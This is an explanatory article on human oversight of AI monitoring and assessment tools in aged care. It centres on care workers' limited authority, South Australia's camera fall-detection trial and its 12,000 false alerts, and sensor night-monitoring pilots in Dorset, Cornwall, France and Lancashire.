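# Human oversight of AI in aged care and healthcare support work

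## Care workers, AI tools and what human oversight means

Human oversight of AI in aged care means people checking, correcting or stopping the AI systems used in nursing homes, home care services and hospitals. Some of these systems monitor residents for falls, some score pain or predict illness, and others draft records or sort people into levels of care. All of them make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human supervision. In aged care, the person closest to the tool is usually a care worker, who may have had only brief training and is not responsible for clinical decisions.

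### The workforce

A care worker gives hands-on care without a professional licence to make clinical decisions. Americans usually call this person a nursing assistant or aide, Canadians a health care aide, and Australians a personal care worker. The work is much the same under each title. Care workers wash and dress people, help them eat and use the toilet, and move them between bed and wheelchair. Many also take blood pressure and temperature, and they tell a nurse what they notice. Because residents stay for months or years, care workers often know them better than anyone else on the staff.

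Counts of this workforce vary with the jobs and settings they include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies*, put the number of American nursing assistant jobs at about 1.5 million in 2025, nearly a third of them in hospitals. The health policy organisation KFF, in *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026), excluded hospitals but added home care aides, and counted 2.3 million people in 2024, two-thirds of them in home care. PHI, an American organisation that campaigns for these workers, gave the broadest count, 5.4 million, in *Restore, Support, Defend* (2026), which also includes those who support people with disabilities. In Australia, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, in *A national registration scheme to support personal care workers* (2025), reported around 310,000 personal care workers, who filled 72 per cent of direct care roles in residential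 homes and almost 90 per cent in the main home care programme.

Training is short in many countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Greece, Iceland, the United Kingdom and the United States as having no qualification requirement for long-term care workers. However, a US federal rule requires aides in nursing homes that take public insurance money to complete at least 75 hours of training, including 16 hours of supervised practice. PHI's *Nursing Assistant Training Requirements by State* shows that 30 states require more, up to 180 hours in Maine. According to KFF, new aides have four months from the start of employment to complete the programme, so some care for residents while they are still training.

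Australia has set no mandatory minimum for training. The usual course is the Certificate III, a vocational certificate with a national benchmark of 1,200 hours. The national training regulator found colleges that delivered it in under 200 hours, according to a training company's white paper on the website of ARIIA (2026), an Australian aged care research body. Most respondents to the health department's 2025 consultation wanted the certificate to become compulsory, and they also asked for a clear definition of what a personal care worker may do. In July 2026 the trade outlet The Weekly Source reported, in *Aged care qualifications to be overhauled as per Royal Commission recommendations*, that skills ministers would strengthen the course with material on medicines, malnutrition, dehydration and restrictive practices.

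In the United States, a registered nurse normally needs a bachelor's degree and earns a median of $97,550 a year, against $42,260 for a nursing assistant. For oversight, the important difference is the nurse's legal authority. Under the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), issued by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, a nurse may delegate a task but never nursing judgement or critical decisions. The care worker who accepts the task must consult the nurse before changing how it is done, and must report any change in the patient's condition so that the nurse can reassess. The nurse remains accountable for the patient overall, and the care worker is accountable for carrying out the task properly.

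A care worker who thinks an AI tool is wrong about a resident can report that to a nurse, but often cannot act on the disagreement themselves.

### Five kinds of tool

Aged care and healthcare support workers now work with five kinds of AI tool. Monitoring tools track a person or a room. For example, a bedside sensor sends an alert to a phone when it detects a fall. Diagnostic aids measure a symptom or suggest a finding, such as an app that scores the pain of a resident who can no longer describe it. Early warning systems use patient records to estimate the risk that someone is getting worse, and might flag a hospital patient who looks likely to need intensive care. Record-writing tools turn speech into documents, such as a home visit note drafted from a recording. Needs assessment tools turn answers about a person's life into a decision about support. For example, an assessor enters how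 far a man can walk and whether he can cook, and the software returns a funding level.

Some of the mistakes these tools make are easier for a person to spot than others. A worker can check a fall alert by going to the room. An error in a care note is harder to notice because it reads like the rest of the note, and a wrong funding level may look reasonable to everyone except the person who depends on the money.

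### What counts as oversight

Human oversight of AI means arrangements that let a person understand, check, override or stop an AI system, and give them the time and authority to do so. To override is to replace the system's output with one's own decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, developed at a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. In this account, oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to it and trains them for it. Several people usually share the work of monitoring the system and intervening when something goes wrong. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer and less severe.

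Sharing oversight matters in care because different people can see different errors. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where somebody corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where developers or managers review weeks of results and retrain or redesign the tool. A third layer, compliance, enforces rules and contracts. A care worker on a night shift can catch a false alert, but she can't tell that the tool misses falls among residents who use walking frames, because finding that pattern takes data from many rooms and nights.

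*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on earlier work to give four requirements for an individual overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted or drunk person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. There is no reason to doubt the motivation of care workers as a group, but delegation rules limit their power to intervene, 75 hours of training limits their knowledge, and a long night shift wears down their control over their own conduct.

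A "human in the loop" often means a person who reviews each output and decides whether and how to use it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who looks at the system's actions only after it has taken them. A nurse who reads an early warning score before calling a doctor is in the loop. If an alert summons an ambulance automatically and a manager reviews the log the next day, the manager is on the loop. Gaube and colleagues warn that either arrangement can create an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

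### One fall alert, followed through

A single example best shows where the means of oversight can be missing. *AI in Long-Term Care* (Min and Min, 2026) proposes that people should judge a tool by the whole chain from signal to care, which it divides into five functions: sensing, inference, verification, response and learning. Its worked example is a fall detector. Suppose a woman with dementia slides off the edge of her bed at three in the morning.

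A sensor first has to register the person's movement, but she may have taken off her wearable sensor because it itched, or a wardrobe door may be blocking the one on the wall. A failed sensor can look the same on a screen as a quiet night, so Min and Min want providers to track missing data and make sure nobody takes a gap in the data to mean that all is well.

The next function, inference, classifies the signal as a fall or not. Developers may have built the software on data from fitter people, whose falls look different from a slow slide to the floor. Frailty, dementia and taking many medicines at once can change what a given score means. The records that developers learn from are also flawed, because nursing homes misclassify falls and report them late.

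If the software does raise an alert, a named person, in this example a nurse or a care worker, has to work out what it means for this woman, considering how she normally moves, whether a doctor changed her medicines last week and what care she wants. Oversight can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is accepting a system's output without enough checking, or missing what the system fails to flag, as when a worker skips a room because it sent no alert. Under the European Union's AI Act, overseers must be able to keep this tendency in mind (European Commission, *Article 14*). Alert fatigue is a slower or absent response to alerts after many false ones, meaning alerts for events that did not happen or did not matter. A camera trial in South Australia generated 12,000 false alerts. Min and Min argue that software that explains its output does not cure either problem, and that an explanation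 can itself create undeserved confidence in the output.

Then somebody has to go to the room, decide whether it is safe to move her, and call a nurse, the family or an ambulance. This step fails for ordinary reasons: two workers each assume that the other has gone, the alert gets lost at the change of shift, or the worker who reaches the woman first has no authority to decide what happens next and the nurse who does is busy on another floor.

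Learning is the last function, and probably the easiest to neglect because it doesn't help the resident that night. The home should record whether the fall was real and how long help took, and use the record to change alert thresholds, training or staffing. Otherwise, the same false alerts and missed falls can recur every night.

Min and Min treat governance as part of all five functions rather than as a sixth. Before introducing the tool, the provider (the organisation that runs the home) should name who verifies alerts and give that person the authority and hours to do it. If staff cannot keep up, the provider should narrow or suspend the tool's use. Min and Min say managers should treat constant overload as a design fault, not as slackness in the workers. They reasonably add that managers should compare a struggling tool with the care residents would get without it, rather than with an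 ideal in which nobody falls.

*AI in Long-Term Care* is a viewpoint article, and its framework is a proposal that no one has yet tested as a whole. The five functions came from the corresponding author's experience overseeing AI projects in long-term care and hospitals in one country. A deliberately selective literature search followed, which found more on sensing and inference than on the three later functions. The framework is useful for identifying where to look for failures, but trials are needed to measure how often each one happens.

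### The invisible human-in-the-loop

In the fall example, Min and Min allow the verifier to be "a nurse or care worker" but require the verifier to have authority to override. Care workers who follow the American delegation guidelines mostly lack that authority, and Min and Min do not resolve this difficulty.

*The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (Sucharitrak, 2026) builds a theory around that gap. Sucharitrak, a certified nursing assistant in California with postgraduate training in data analytics, argues that AI policy assumes a capable person who controls the machine. In long-term care, the person in that position is most often a nursing assistant, who starts the tool, feeds it information and corrects its mistakes, but had no part in choosing it and cannot overrule it. Sucharitrak calls this worker the invisible human-in-the-loop.

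Four attributes define the situation:

- The AI sits inside a task, such as lifting a resident or writing up a meal, and not inside a clinical decision.
- It assists a worker who has no clinical decision-making authority.
- The worker's agency is "mediated": she can operate and correct the tool within limits that others have set, and has no say in its design or governance.
- Any benefit depends on an interface that people with little training, and sometimes limited literacy or a different first language, can use.

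Record writing shows how the attributes combine. If software drafts the notes, the aide's work changes from writing to checking, and she may not be able to check a note that she cannot easily read or change. Errors then enter the record unnoticed, and nurses and doctors base later decisions on it. Training does not reliably solve this problem. In one Swedish survey that Sucharitrak cites, only 52.1 per cent of assistant nurses had received training in the care technology they worked with.

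The concept rests on 65 sources. Of these, 33 are empirical studies, and only a minority of those studies looked at nursing assistants as a separate group. Most covered nursing staff or care workers in general, and a few came from hospitals and clinics. Sucharitrak drew the four attributes from this related evidence, working alone and without formally assessing the studies' quality, and says that research on nursing assistants still has to confirm them. The concept also cannot show how common the powerless arrangement is, because by definition it excludes aides who help design a system and can overrule it.

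The claim that aides cannot override a tool is also somewhat too broad. Checking a room after a fall alert and finding nobody on the floor takes no nursing judgement, so a provider could let care workers close such alerts themselves. Deciding that a resident who did fall needs no examination requires clinical judgement. Much everyday care is between these cases. For example, a pain score may seem too low to the care worker who washes the resident each morning. That worker may have the best evidence that the tool is wrong but lack the authority to act on it. Oversight then depends on whether the worker's report reaches a nurse who has time to consider it.

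### What tools do to skill

A care worker's report is useful only as long as she can still notice what the tool misses. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a tool now does the task. For example, a worker who stops reading faces for pain because an app scores them may get worse at it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the ability because the tool was there from the start of training. It could matter more than deskilling in a workforce with high turnover and short training courses, where there are always many beginners.

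Augmentation is the hopeful case, in which a worker uses a tool to do more or better work without being replaced by it. The National Council on Aging, an American charity, takes this view of home care in three federally supported reports that ConsumerAffairs summarised in August 2026. It describes AI as a possible "workforce multiplier" that could cut paperwork and leave more time for people, and cites early research suggesting that AI is likelier to augment home care jobs than to eliminate them. It also warns agencies not to spend on AI in place of better wages, training and working conditions.

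## The South Australian camera trial and its 12,000 false alerts

From March 2021 to March 2022, South Australia's health department, SA Health, tested a fall detector of this kind in two working care homes. AI software analysed footage and sound from cameras and microphones for signs of trouble. The system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could confirm as real events. By the final months staff no longer answered every alert, and at least one they left unanswered was for a resident who had fallen. Most of the figures that the press and parliament later used come from the *Evaluation of the CCTV Pilot Project* (2022), which SA Health commissioned from the consultancy PwC.

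### Why the state tried cameras

The trial grew out of the abuse of older people in care. In 2015 a carer abused a resident of an Adelaide nursing home, and a camera hidden by the resident's daughter exposed it, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022). The mistreatment of residents at Oakden, a mental health facility for older people, also caused a scandal, and a national royal commission on aged care followed. The government wanted to learn whether residents and families would accept audiovisual monitoring and whether it could make care safer, according to South Australian Hansard (2020), the state parliament's official record.

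The trial covered fewer homes than planned and cost more. Frank Pangallo, a member of the upper house who had lobbied for bedroom cameras, complained in South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022) that the state had promised at least five homes on a budget of $500,000. The first partner, Care Protect, which monitors care homes in the United Kingdom, pulled out. Pangallo said the company feared for its intellectual property, while Stephen Wade, then health minister, told parliament in 2019 that the two sides could not resolve operational and technical issues, according to South Australian Hansard. SA Health then held an open tender and chose Sturdie Trade Services, an Adelaide company. The trial ran in two homes and cost $839,564 against a budget of $785,000, according to the government's written reply in South Australian Hansard. The final cost was about $20,500 for each resident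 who agreed to a bedroom camera.

The two homes were the aged care service of Mount Pleasant District Hospital, in the hills outside Adelaide, and Northgate House, a residential mental health service for older people. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of the 57 residents, or their guardians, agreed to bedroom recording. They could withdraw at any time. Cameras in the common areas did not depend on individual consent.

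Consent is harder to get right than it appears from those numbers. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) notes that about two-thirds of aged care residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment, so a resident may forget having agreed. A consent form signed on arrival also becomes less adequate over time, because as residents decline, more of their washing and toileting happens in the bedroom, in front of the camera.

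### From the camera to the bedside

The software ran on a server and searched for falls, residents needing assistance, calls for help and screams. When it detected one of these, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre. An operator there phoned the home, and a staff member on duty went to check.

The operators could not filter out mistakes. They saw no footage, as Alalouff reported for the security trade outlet IFSEC Insider, and Wade told parliament in March 2021 that they were not health professionals, according to South Australian Hansard. The design put an operator between the software and the care staff, but the operator only passed on a text message by telephone, so the first person able to judge the alert was the nurse or care worker who had to stop what she was doing. The system saved the 90 seconds before each event and the five minutes after it for an authorised person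 to review.

Calibration took four months and cut into the active part of the trial. The supplier turned down the microphones because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, and patched the software so it could tell a person from a coat draped over a chair. The supplier's staff also acted out movements on site for the system to learn from. Wade visited Mount Pleasant in the early weeks, and according to South Australian Hansard, a staff member there told him that flicking open a garbage bag was enough to set off the alarm.

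### The year in numbers

SA Health and the homes had expected up to 10 false alerts a day. The 12,000 in a year averaged about 33 a day across the two sites, roughly triple the expected maximum, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*.

False alerts overwhelmed staff in the first few months, then spiked again after October 2021, when the supplier introduced a new type of fall alert. They became less frequent towards the end, but PwC still found a high number every month. Staff paused the alerts 18 times to cope, according to the news site Crikey (2022), which also reported that 70 per cent of staff saw no improvement in their ability to respond to safety events. Only a third had felt at all ready when the trial began, and some employees who joined later did not know it was running.

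The system also missed most real events. According to Alalouff's account of the evaluation, it detected under 2 per cent of them between July and December 2021 and 22 per cent between January and March 2022. Some of the missed events may have happened in the 16 bedrooms without an active camera, but a system that misses nearly four in five events at its best is still a weak safeguard. These figures are hard to reconcile with Crikey's statement that the software detected real falls accurately.

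PwC's figure of 12,000 counts alerts that nobody verified as true, so it may include a few real events from the period when staff no longer answered every alert. It is still probably close to the number of false alerts, since two homes with 57 residents do not have thousands of falls and emergencies in a year.

The software performed best in the last three months, when staff could no longer respond to every alert. By then they had dealt with false alerts for most of a year. The supplier could have logged alerts without sending them to anyone while it tuned the software, which would have saved the staff's attention for when the alerts were useful. PwC made a similar recommendation for more testing in context before a trial that covers a whole home.

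### Why a kneeling worker counted as a fall

A large share of the false alerts came from staff movements. Nurses and care workers often drop to one knee, which carers call the knight's position, to help a resident who is seated or in bed. In October 2021 the supplier added a "sit fall" alert that covered just this kind of sinking, bent-knee movement, which may well be a fall when a resident does it but is probably part of the job when a care worker does.

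The software detected the movement its makers had programmed it to detect, but it could not reliably distinguish that movement from ordinary care. PwC also found that residents who moved about their rooms or often called out set off more alerts, as did cluttered furniture. A worker's body could block the camera's view of a resident. These conditions are common in care homes, and probably more so in a mental health service like Northgate House.

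Alerts set off by a worker kneeling beside a resident were also wasteful because the worker was already there to help. Holding back fall alerts whenever staff are present would require software that can recognise staff, and would also suppress alerts for falls caused by workers, which the cameras were partly there to catch.

One of the triggers was originally labelled "violence", and workers disliked receiving alerts that implied they were abusing the people they cared for, when so many of those alerts were false. The trigger was later renamed "assist".

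Researchers are still working on the same problem. *TaFall* (2026), which describes a fall detector based on heat sensors, attributes some of the detector's remaining false alarms to everyday activities with fall-like motion. In *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025) combined fixed rules with a language model to suppress, delay or check alerts when many residents are together, such as at mealtimes. They tested the approach with 28 residents of a care home.

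### The arithmetic of rare events

Better software would have helped less than one might expect, because falls are rare compared with all the movements that look a bit like falls. A short calculation makes this clear. Let *f* be the number of falls a day, *s* the sensitivity (the share of falls that trigger an alert) and *a* the number of false alerts a day. Then:

share of alerts that are real = (*f* × *s*) / (*f* × *s* + *a*)

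*The relationship between fall incidents and place of birth* (Huang, Wabe and colleagues, 2023) reports 9.28 falls per 1,000 resident days in 25 Sydney care homes, which gives a reasonable guess for *f*. A resident day is one resident living in a home for one day, so at that rate 57 residents would have 57 × 9.28 / 1,000 = 0.53 falls a day, or about one every two days.

Here *s* is assumed to be 80 per cent, and *a* is the trial's 33. The value for *s* is generous, since the trial never came near it, but *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* reports a slightly higher figure for its most promising method on real falls.

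The system then sends 0.53 × 0.8 = 0.42 real alerts a day alongside 33 false ones, so the share of real alerts is 0.42 / (0.42 + 33), about 1.3 per cent or roughly one in 79. If each false alert takes five minutes (the phone call, the walk, the look round the room, the walk back), staff lose two and three-quarter hours a day, or about 1,000 hours over the year. The five minutes are an assumption, but the loss would still be about 500 hours at half that time, and about 2,000 at double.

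| Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time on false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 (as in the trial) | 0.42 | 1.3% | 2 h 45 min |
| 80% | 16.5 (half) | 0.42 | 2.5% | 1 h 23 min |
| 80% | 10 (what SA Health expected) | 0.42 | 4.1% | 50 min |
| 22% | 33 (as in the trial) | 0.12 | 0.4% | 2 h 45 min |
| 22% | 16.5 (half) | 0.12 | 0.7% | 1 h 23 min |

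Halving the false alerts saves more than an hour and twenty minutes of work a day, but it changes little for the worker who answers the phone, because 39 out of 40 trips are still for false alerts, compared with 78 out of 79 before. Even the 10 false alerts a day that management had called acceptable would mean about 24 for each real fall. For half of all alerts to be real, false alerts would have to drop to 0.42 a day, about one seventy-eighth of what the trial produced.

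The last two rows use the 22 per cent detection rate from the trial's final months. At that rate, a real fall alert would arrive roughly once every nine days, among about 280 false ones.

These figures are rough and leave out real screams and calls for help, which the system also tried to detect. Even with five times as many real events, 94 per cent of alerts in the first row would still be false. A lower fall rate would reduce the share of alerts that are real. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* reports 1,249 falls a year per 1,000 residents in British homes, which would bring that share in the first row down to about 0.5 per cent.

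Developers' accuracy figures tend to hide how many false alarms a detector raises. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a detector with a specificity of 95.5 per cent (the share of harmless movements it correctly ignores) still raised more than five false alarms an hour. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* tested several algorithms that were right about 94 per cent of the time, but for most of them only 17 to 24 per cent of alarms were real falls.

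*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports a test of a wearable detector on nine residents of a Canadian care home. The device caught the one fall that happened in 214 hours of recording and gave 10 false alarms, or about 0.05 an hour. At that rate, 57 residents wearing it around the clock would set off about 64 false alarms a day, nearly twice the South Australian number. One small test can't settle much, but it suggests that the trial's false alert rate was fairly ordinary for this technology, unlike its detection rate.

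### What false alerts do to the people who answer them

PwC's evidence of alert fatigue consists of staff reports, the 18 pauses and the one fall that nobody attended. It can't show what share of alerts staff ignored, or how that share grew. Closer measurements are available from hospitals, where alarms are far more frequent and come mostly from bedside monitors.

Frequent alarms slow staff responses, but much more for minor alarms than for serious ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and it took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow them by one second. For minor alarms the median was 132 seconds, and fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff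 seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms they believe in and let the others wait.

Nurses who report a larger share of non-actionable alarms also report more alarm fatigue. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who said under 30 per cent of their alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those who said over 70 per cent were. The survey was taken at one point in time, so tired nurses may have judged more alarms to be useless. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of this research, lists delayed responses among its findings and reports that more than half of nurses silence or disable alarms.

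The South Australian staff did much the same when they paused the system. Their alerts were probably harder to take seriously than the Swedish ones, because every alert came the same way, by telephone, and well over 95 per cent were false. Answering one also meant walking to another room, and staff said this took time away from caring for residents and giving medicines.

The unanswered fall is therefore unsurprising, whatever the professional rules imply about the responsibility of staff who did not go. Without the cameras, nobody would have received an alert about that fall, so the resident was arguably no worse off than in a home without such a system. This argument holds only if staff made their usual rounds. In *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, written for the older people's organisation COTA SA, Slater (2022) reports a concern that staff may visit residents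 less because they rely on remote monitoring. Staff had little reason to rely on it by the last months of this trial.

### "Botched", or broadly accepted

Chris Picton, who was health minister when PwC's report came out, called the trial "botched" and compared it to the boy who cried wolf. He said the state would have to start from scratch. Picton belonged to the Labor Party and the trial to the previous Liberal government, so he had reasons to be harsh. Pangallo, who did not object to bedroom cameras in principle, was harsher still, calling the trial an "unmitigated disaster". The Liberal spokeswoman Penny Pratt replied that attending to some patients too often was better than doing nothing. ANMF (SA Branch)'s *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022) says the nurses' union had told the state from the outset to put the money into staff, training and wages.

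The federal health department, which had helped pay for the trial, viewed it more favourably. Its spokeswoman told the ABC (*Aged care CCTV trial using artificial intelligence*, 2022) that residents, families and staff had broadly accepted the cameras, and that the false alerts had put nobody in danger. PwC's findings on residents support the first claim. Residents were mostly unconcerned by the false alerts, and a few found the extra visits comforting. Surveys of staff and families found no significant worry about privacy or the security of the footage, although the union reported that many staff felt uneasy about the devices' effect on residents' dignity.

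That acceptance counts for something, since a camera in the bedroom is a lot to ask of anyone. But the 16 residents without bedroom recording, or people acting for them, had already opted out of the most intrusive part, which probably makes the results look more favourable. The department's claim about danger is weaker. False alerts may not have led directly to any injury, but they delayed other residents' care and are the most likely reason that nobody went to a person on the floor.

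Both readings can be right. Residents can be content with cameras whose software doesn't work, and the minister's complaint was mainly about the software and the workload. COTA SA, which had backed the trial, took a similar view. Slater calls the technology not yet fit for purpose and the lessons useful.

### What the evaluation could not show

PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the safety or quality of care. Dementia Australia cites the trial as a sign that video surveillance may disrupt care and so lower its quality, a stronger claim than PwC made.

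The null result is weak evidence about whether a better system would help. For six months this one detected under 2 per cent of real events, so it could hardly have changed outcomes for residents, and PwC did not assess the capability of the technology. The trial was even less informative about abuse, which was the reason for running it. Abuse is rarer than falls, so two small homes offer little chance of measuring a change, and the four triggers would miss neglect or any cruelty that made no noise.

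The wider evidence on fall detection is not encouraging. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reviewed studies from hospitals and long-term care. Nine of them counted falls, and only one found that a detection system significantly reduced them, by 1.6 a month. But the number of falls may be the wrong measure, because a detector raises an alert after the person has fallen. Wade's argument for the cameras, recorded in South Australian Hansard, was that somebody with a head injury and a possible bleed needs help fast. For that purpose, the outcome to measure is how many minutes people spend on the floor.

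After PwC reported, SA Health left the equipment in both homes but switched it off. The state then used the Office for Ageing Well's *Technology in Aged Care* consultation to ask the public which kinds of monitoring they would accept. The federal department said it was not considering further trials. Later night monitoring systems in Dorset, Sweden and Japan faced the same problem with false alerts.

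## Night monitoring in care homes: Dorset, Sweden and Japan

Most care homes check on residents at set times during the night. Each check can wake the resident, and staff may not know about a fall that happens between checks. Night monitoring systems replace some of these checks with bedroom sensors that alert a worker's phone when something seems wrong. The South Australian cameras mostly added work. Dorset also wanted its sensors to remove some work, so the sensors' value depends on what staff stop doing as well as on what they detect.

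### How the sensors learn a normal night

In early 2025, care homes in Dorset, on the south coast of England, began installing bedroom sensors made by Ally Cares, with money from a government programme to digitise social care. Each home could receive up to £10,000, according to Dorset Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes project launched*. *Dorset Council*, a case study by the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, describes a plan for 184 sensors in six homes, training for day and night shifts, and reviews after three and six months.

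Each sensor contains a microphone and an infrared motion detector. For two weeks, software collects one resident's sounds and movements at night and uses machine learning to build a profile of what is typical for that person. Staff should switch the sensor off during the day so daytime activity does not distort the profile. The software then compares each night with the profile and sends two kinds of message to an app on the staff's phones. It sends direct alerts when the sensor picks up coughing, speech or movement. "Behavioural insights" describe slower changes, such as a resident sleeping less or coughing more than usual, and staff can add them to the resident's digital care record.

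This design avoids two faults of the South Australian trial. Alerts go straight to the worker instead of through an off-site operator, and the software compares each resident with their own past nights. In principle, a man who mutters in his sleep every night should trigger fewer alerts than a normally silent woman who starts calling out.

However, the profile is reliable only if the fortnight it is based on was typical for the resident. If a resident has a chest infection during those two weeks, the software may treat heavy coughing as normal. Someone who has just moved in may sleep badly at first, and a person with dementia may have no settled pattern to learn. Staff therefore need to know when to discard a profile and start again.

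### What Dorset reported

BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) gives the results for the six homes, which are in the council's own area (Bournemouth, Christchurch and Poole) and the neighbouring Dorset Council area. It compares the periods before and after installation.

| Measure | Change after installation |
|---|---|
| Total falls | −49.2% |
| Unwitnessed bedroom falls | −58.2% |
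| Ambulance call-outs | −63.7% |
| Transfers to hospital | −79.3% |
| Days in hospital | −72.6% |
| Safeguarding notices | −51.9% |

Of the six homes, five had positive outcomes, four cut back their scheduled night checks, and three reported that residents slept better.

Total falls rose in the sixth home. Ally Cares' *Dorset ICB Case Study* presents the percentages as results for the whole programme, adjusted for reporting periods of different lengths, so the improvement includes that home's results.

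The drop in falls is also probably too large to be chance. At the fall rates measured in British and Sydney care homes, 184 residents would have about 115 to 310 falls in six months, and a number that large rarely halves by chance. The cause of the drop is harder to know because the pilot had no comparison group.

Homes volunteered for the pilot, and Ally Cares reports that the baseline figures came from the application process. A home that has just had a run of falls has good reason to apply, and its numbers would probably improve anyway, because bad runs tend to end (regression to the mean). The homes also needed digital care records and strong wi-fi to qualify, and their managers presumably wanted to change how nights worked.

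Changes in record-keeping are a less likely explanation, because sensors should help staff find out about more falls, which would raise the count. The count could still drop if staff who make fewer rounds miss some falls that the sensors also miss. But homes also identified 29.6 per cent more residents as being at high risk of falling. Ally Cares reports that the Dorset Integrated Care System, the partnership of health and council services behind the pilot, interpreted this as better identification of risk. If so, some of the improvement may come from other things staff do for high-risk residents, such as lowering the bed or asking for a review of medicines.

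Hospital transfers fell much further than falls did. If all the transfers followed falls, each fall became about 59 per cent less likely to lead to a transfer (0.207 / 0.508 = 0.41). Ally Cares suggests this is because staff detected problems earlier. Quick help can prevent the harm from lying on the floor for hours, but it can't undo a broken hip, so such a steep drop suggests that homes or ambulance crews were also sending fewer people to hospital for other reasons.

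Only the councils that ran the programme and the company that sold the sensors have published these figures, and all of them have an interest in what they show. BCP Council announced the results before the NHS had published the full report.

### What comparison groups add

Cornwall ran a similar pilot and did have other homes to compare. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes seven homes that completed the pilot in 2024, each with one of four approved products. Researchers at HDRC Cornwall compared these homes' ambulance records with those of other homes in the county, using data on 183 homes from April 2021 to December 2024. Falls and the call-outs they caused were already declining across Cornwall before the pilot, and the pilot homes followed the same trend. According to the evaluation, any direct effect of the sensors was "at best modest".

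The drop in ambulance call-outs seemed to come mainly from "Hear & Treat", an NHS approach in which staff resolve suitable cases by telephone without sending an ambulance. In a study of the seven homes alone, the whole drop might have looked like an effect of the sensors. The same ambulance service covers Dorset, so part of Dorset's 63.7 per cent may also be due to Hear & Treat.

Cornwall's evaluation can't rule out a benefit. Few homes took part, they used different products, and the researchers started work after the sensors were running. Several homes with the same ceiling-mounted system had very few falls while it was live, which may mean that some products work better than others.

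A randomised trial in France found a much larger effect. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) reports on 213 residents of three nursing homes who were assigned to bedrooms with or without a fall detector. The trial ran from 2012 to 2017, so the technology is old. Between 8 pm and 7 am, the detector sent a message to staff phones and computers after a fall. A geriatrician could then look into the cause and change the resident's care. Over 12 months, monitored residents averaged 0.24 serious falls each, against 0.49 in the comparison group, and 1.08 falls of any kind, against 1.58.

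Although the detector worked only at night, the gap in falls between the groups was wider by day. Monitored residents had 47 falls in the morning and afternoon, against 90 in the comparison group, or 45 per cent fewer per resident. At night they had 58 falls against 76, or 20 per cent fewer per resident. A care plan written after a night-time fall might also prevent daytime falls, and Sawadogo and colleagues attribute the benefit to this kind of follow-up. Biased reporting could also explain the gap, because staff knew which residents had the detector. The researchers suspect that staff who disliked it paid closer attention to falls in the comparison group.

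More residents also died or left the study in the monitored group (31 of 104) than in the other (18 of 109). The published rates divide by everyone who started, which makes the detector look better than it should, because people who leave early have less time in which to fall. If all the recorded falls belonged to residents who stayed for the full year, then among those residents 29 per cent of the monitored group had a serious fall, compared with 40 per cent of the other group. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p is about 0.15). The gap for falls of any kind, 48 per cent against 66 per cent, would be less likely to be chance.

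Other trials have been inconclusive. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* reports that one trial recorded 44 per cent fewer injurious falls with a detection system and another 60 per cent more, but neither result was statistically significant. The reviewers judged four of the five randomised trials they found to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

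British officials sound more confident. NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026) describes a scheme that put 800 Nobi ceiling lights with built-in AI into 80 homes in north-west England over two years. Lancaster University evaluated the scheme and announced the result in *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third*. LaingBuisson News' *Care homes reduce risk of falls following smart lighting evaluation* reports a reduction of around 32 per cent in the risk of falls across 68 homes. The scheme is much larger than Dorset's, which counts in its favour. But 800 lights in 80 homes averages only ten per home, so staff probably had to choose which residents got one. If they chose people who had recently fallen, regression to the mean would explain some of the improvement here too.

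In *Social Services*, a written answer to parliament, health minister Merron (2026) put the effect of such lamps higher, at 37 to 49 per cent fewer falls and "long lies" on the floor. She also promised new standards for falls technology within a year. The government has asked NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, to define what evidence these products should have.

There is less evidence from people's own homes. The research organisation RAND describes evidence on how home sensors work in social care, and what they achieve, as scarce. *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies' Influence on Home Care Clients' Ability to Stay* (Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in two Canadian provinces with 313 pairs, each a home care client and a relative or friend who looked after them. About a third of the pairs received a tailored set of motion sensors, door contacts,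 pressure mats, cameras or fall pendants. The trial tested whether monitored clients could stay at home for longer over the following year, without moving into long-term care or into hospital to wait for a place.

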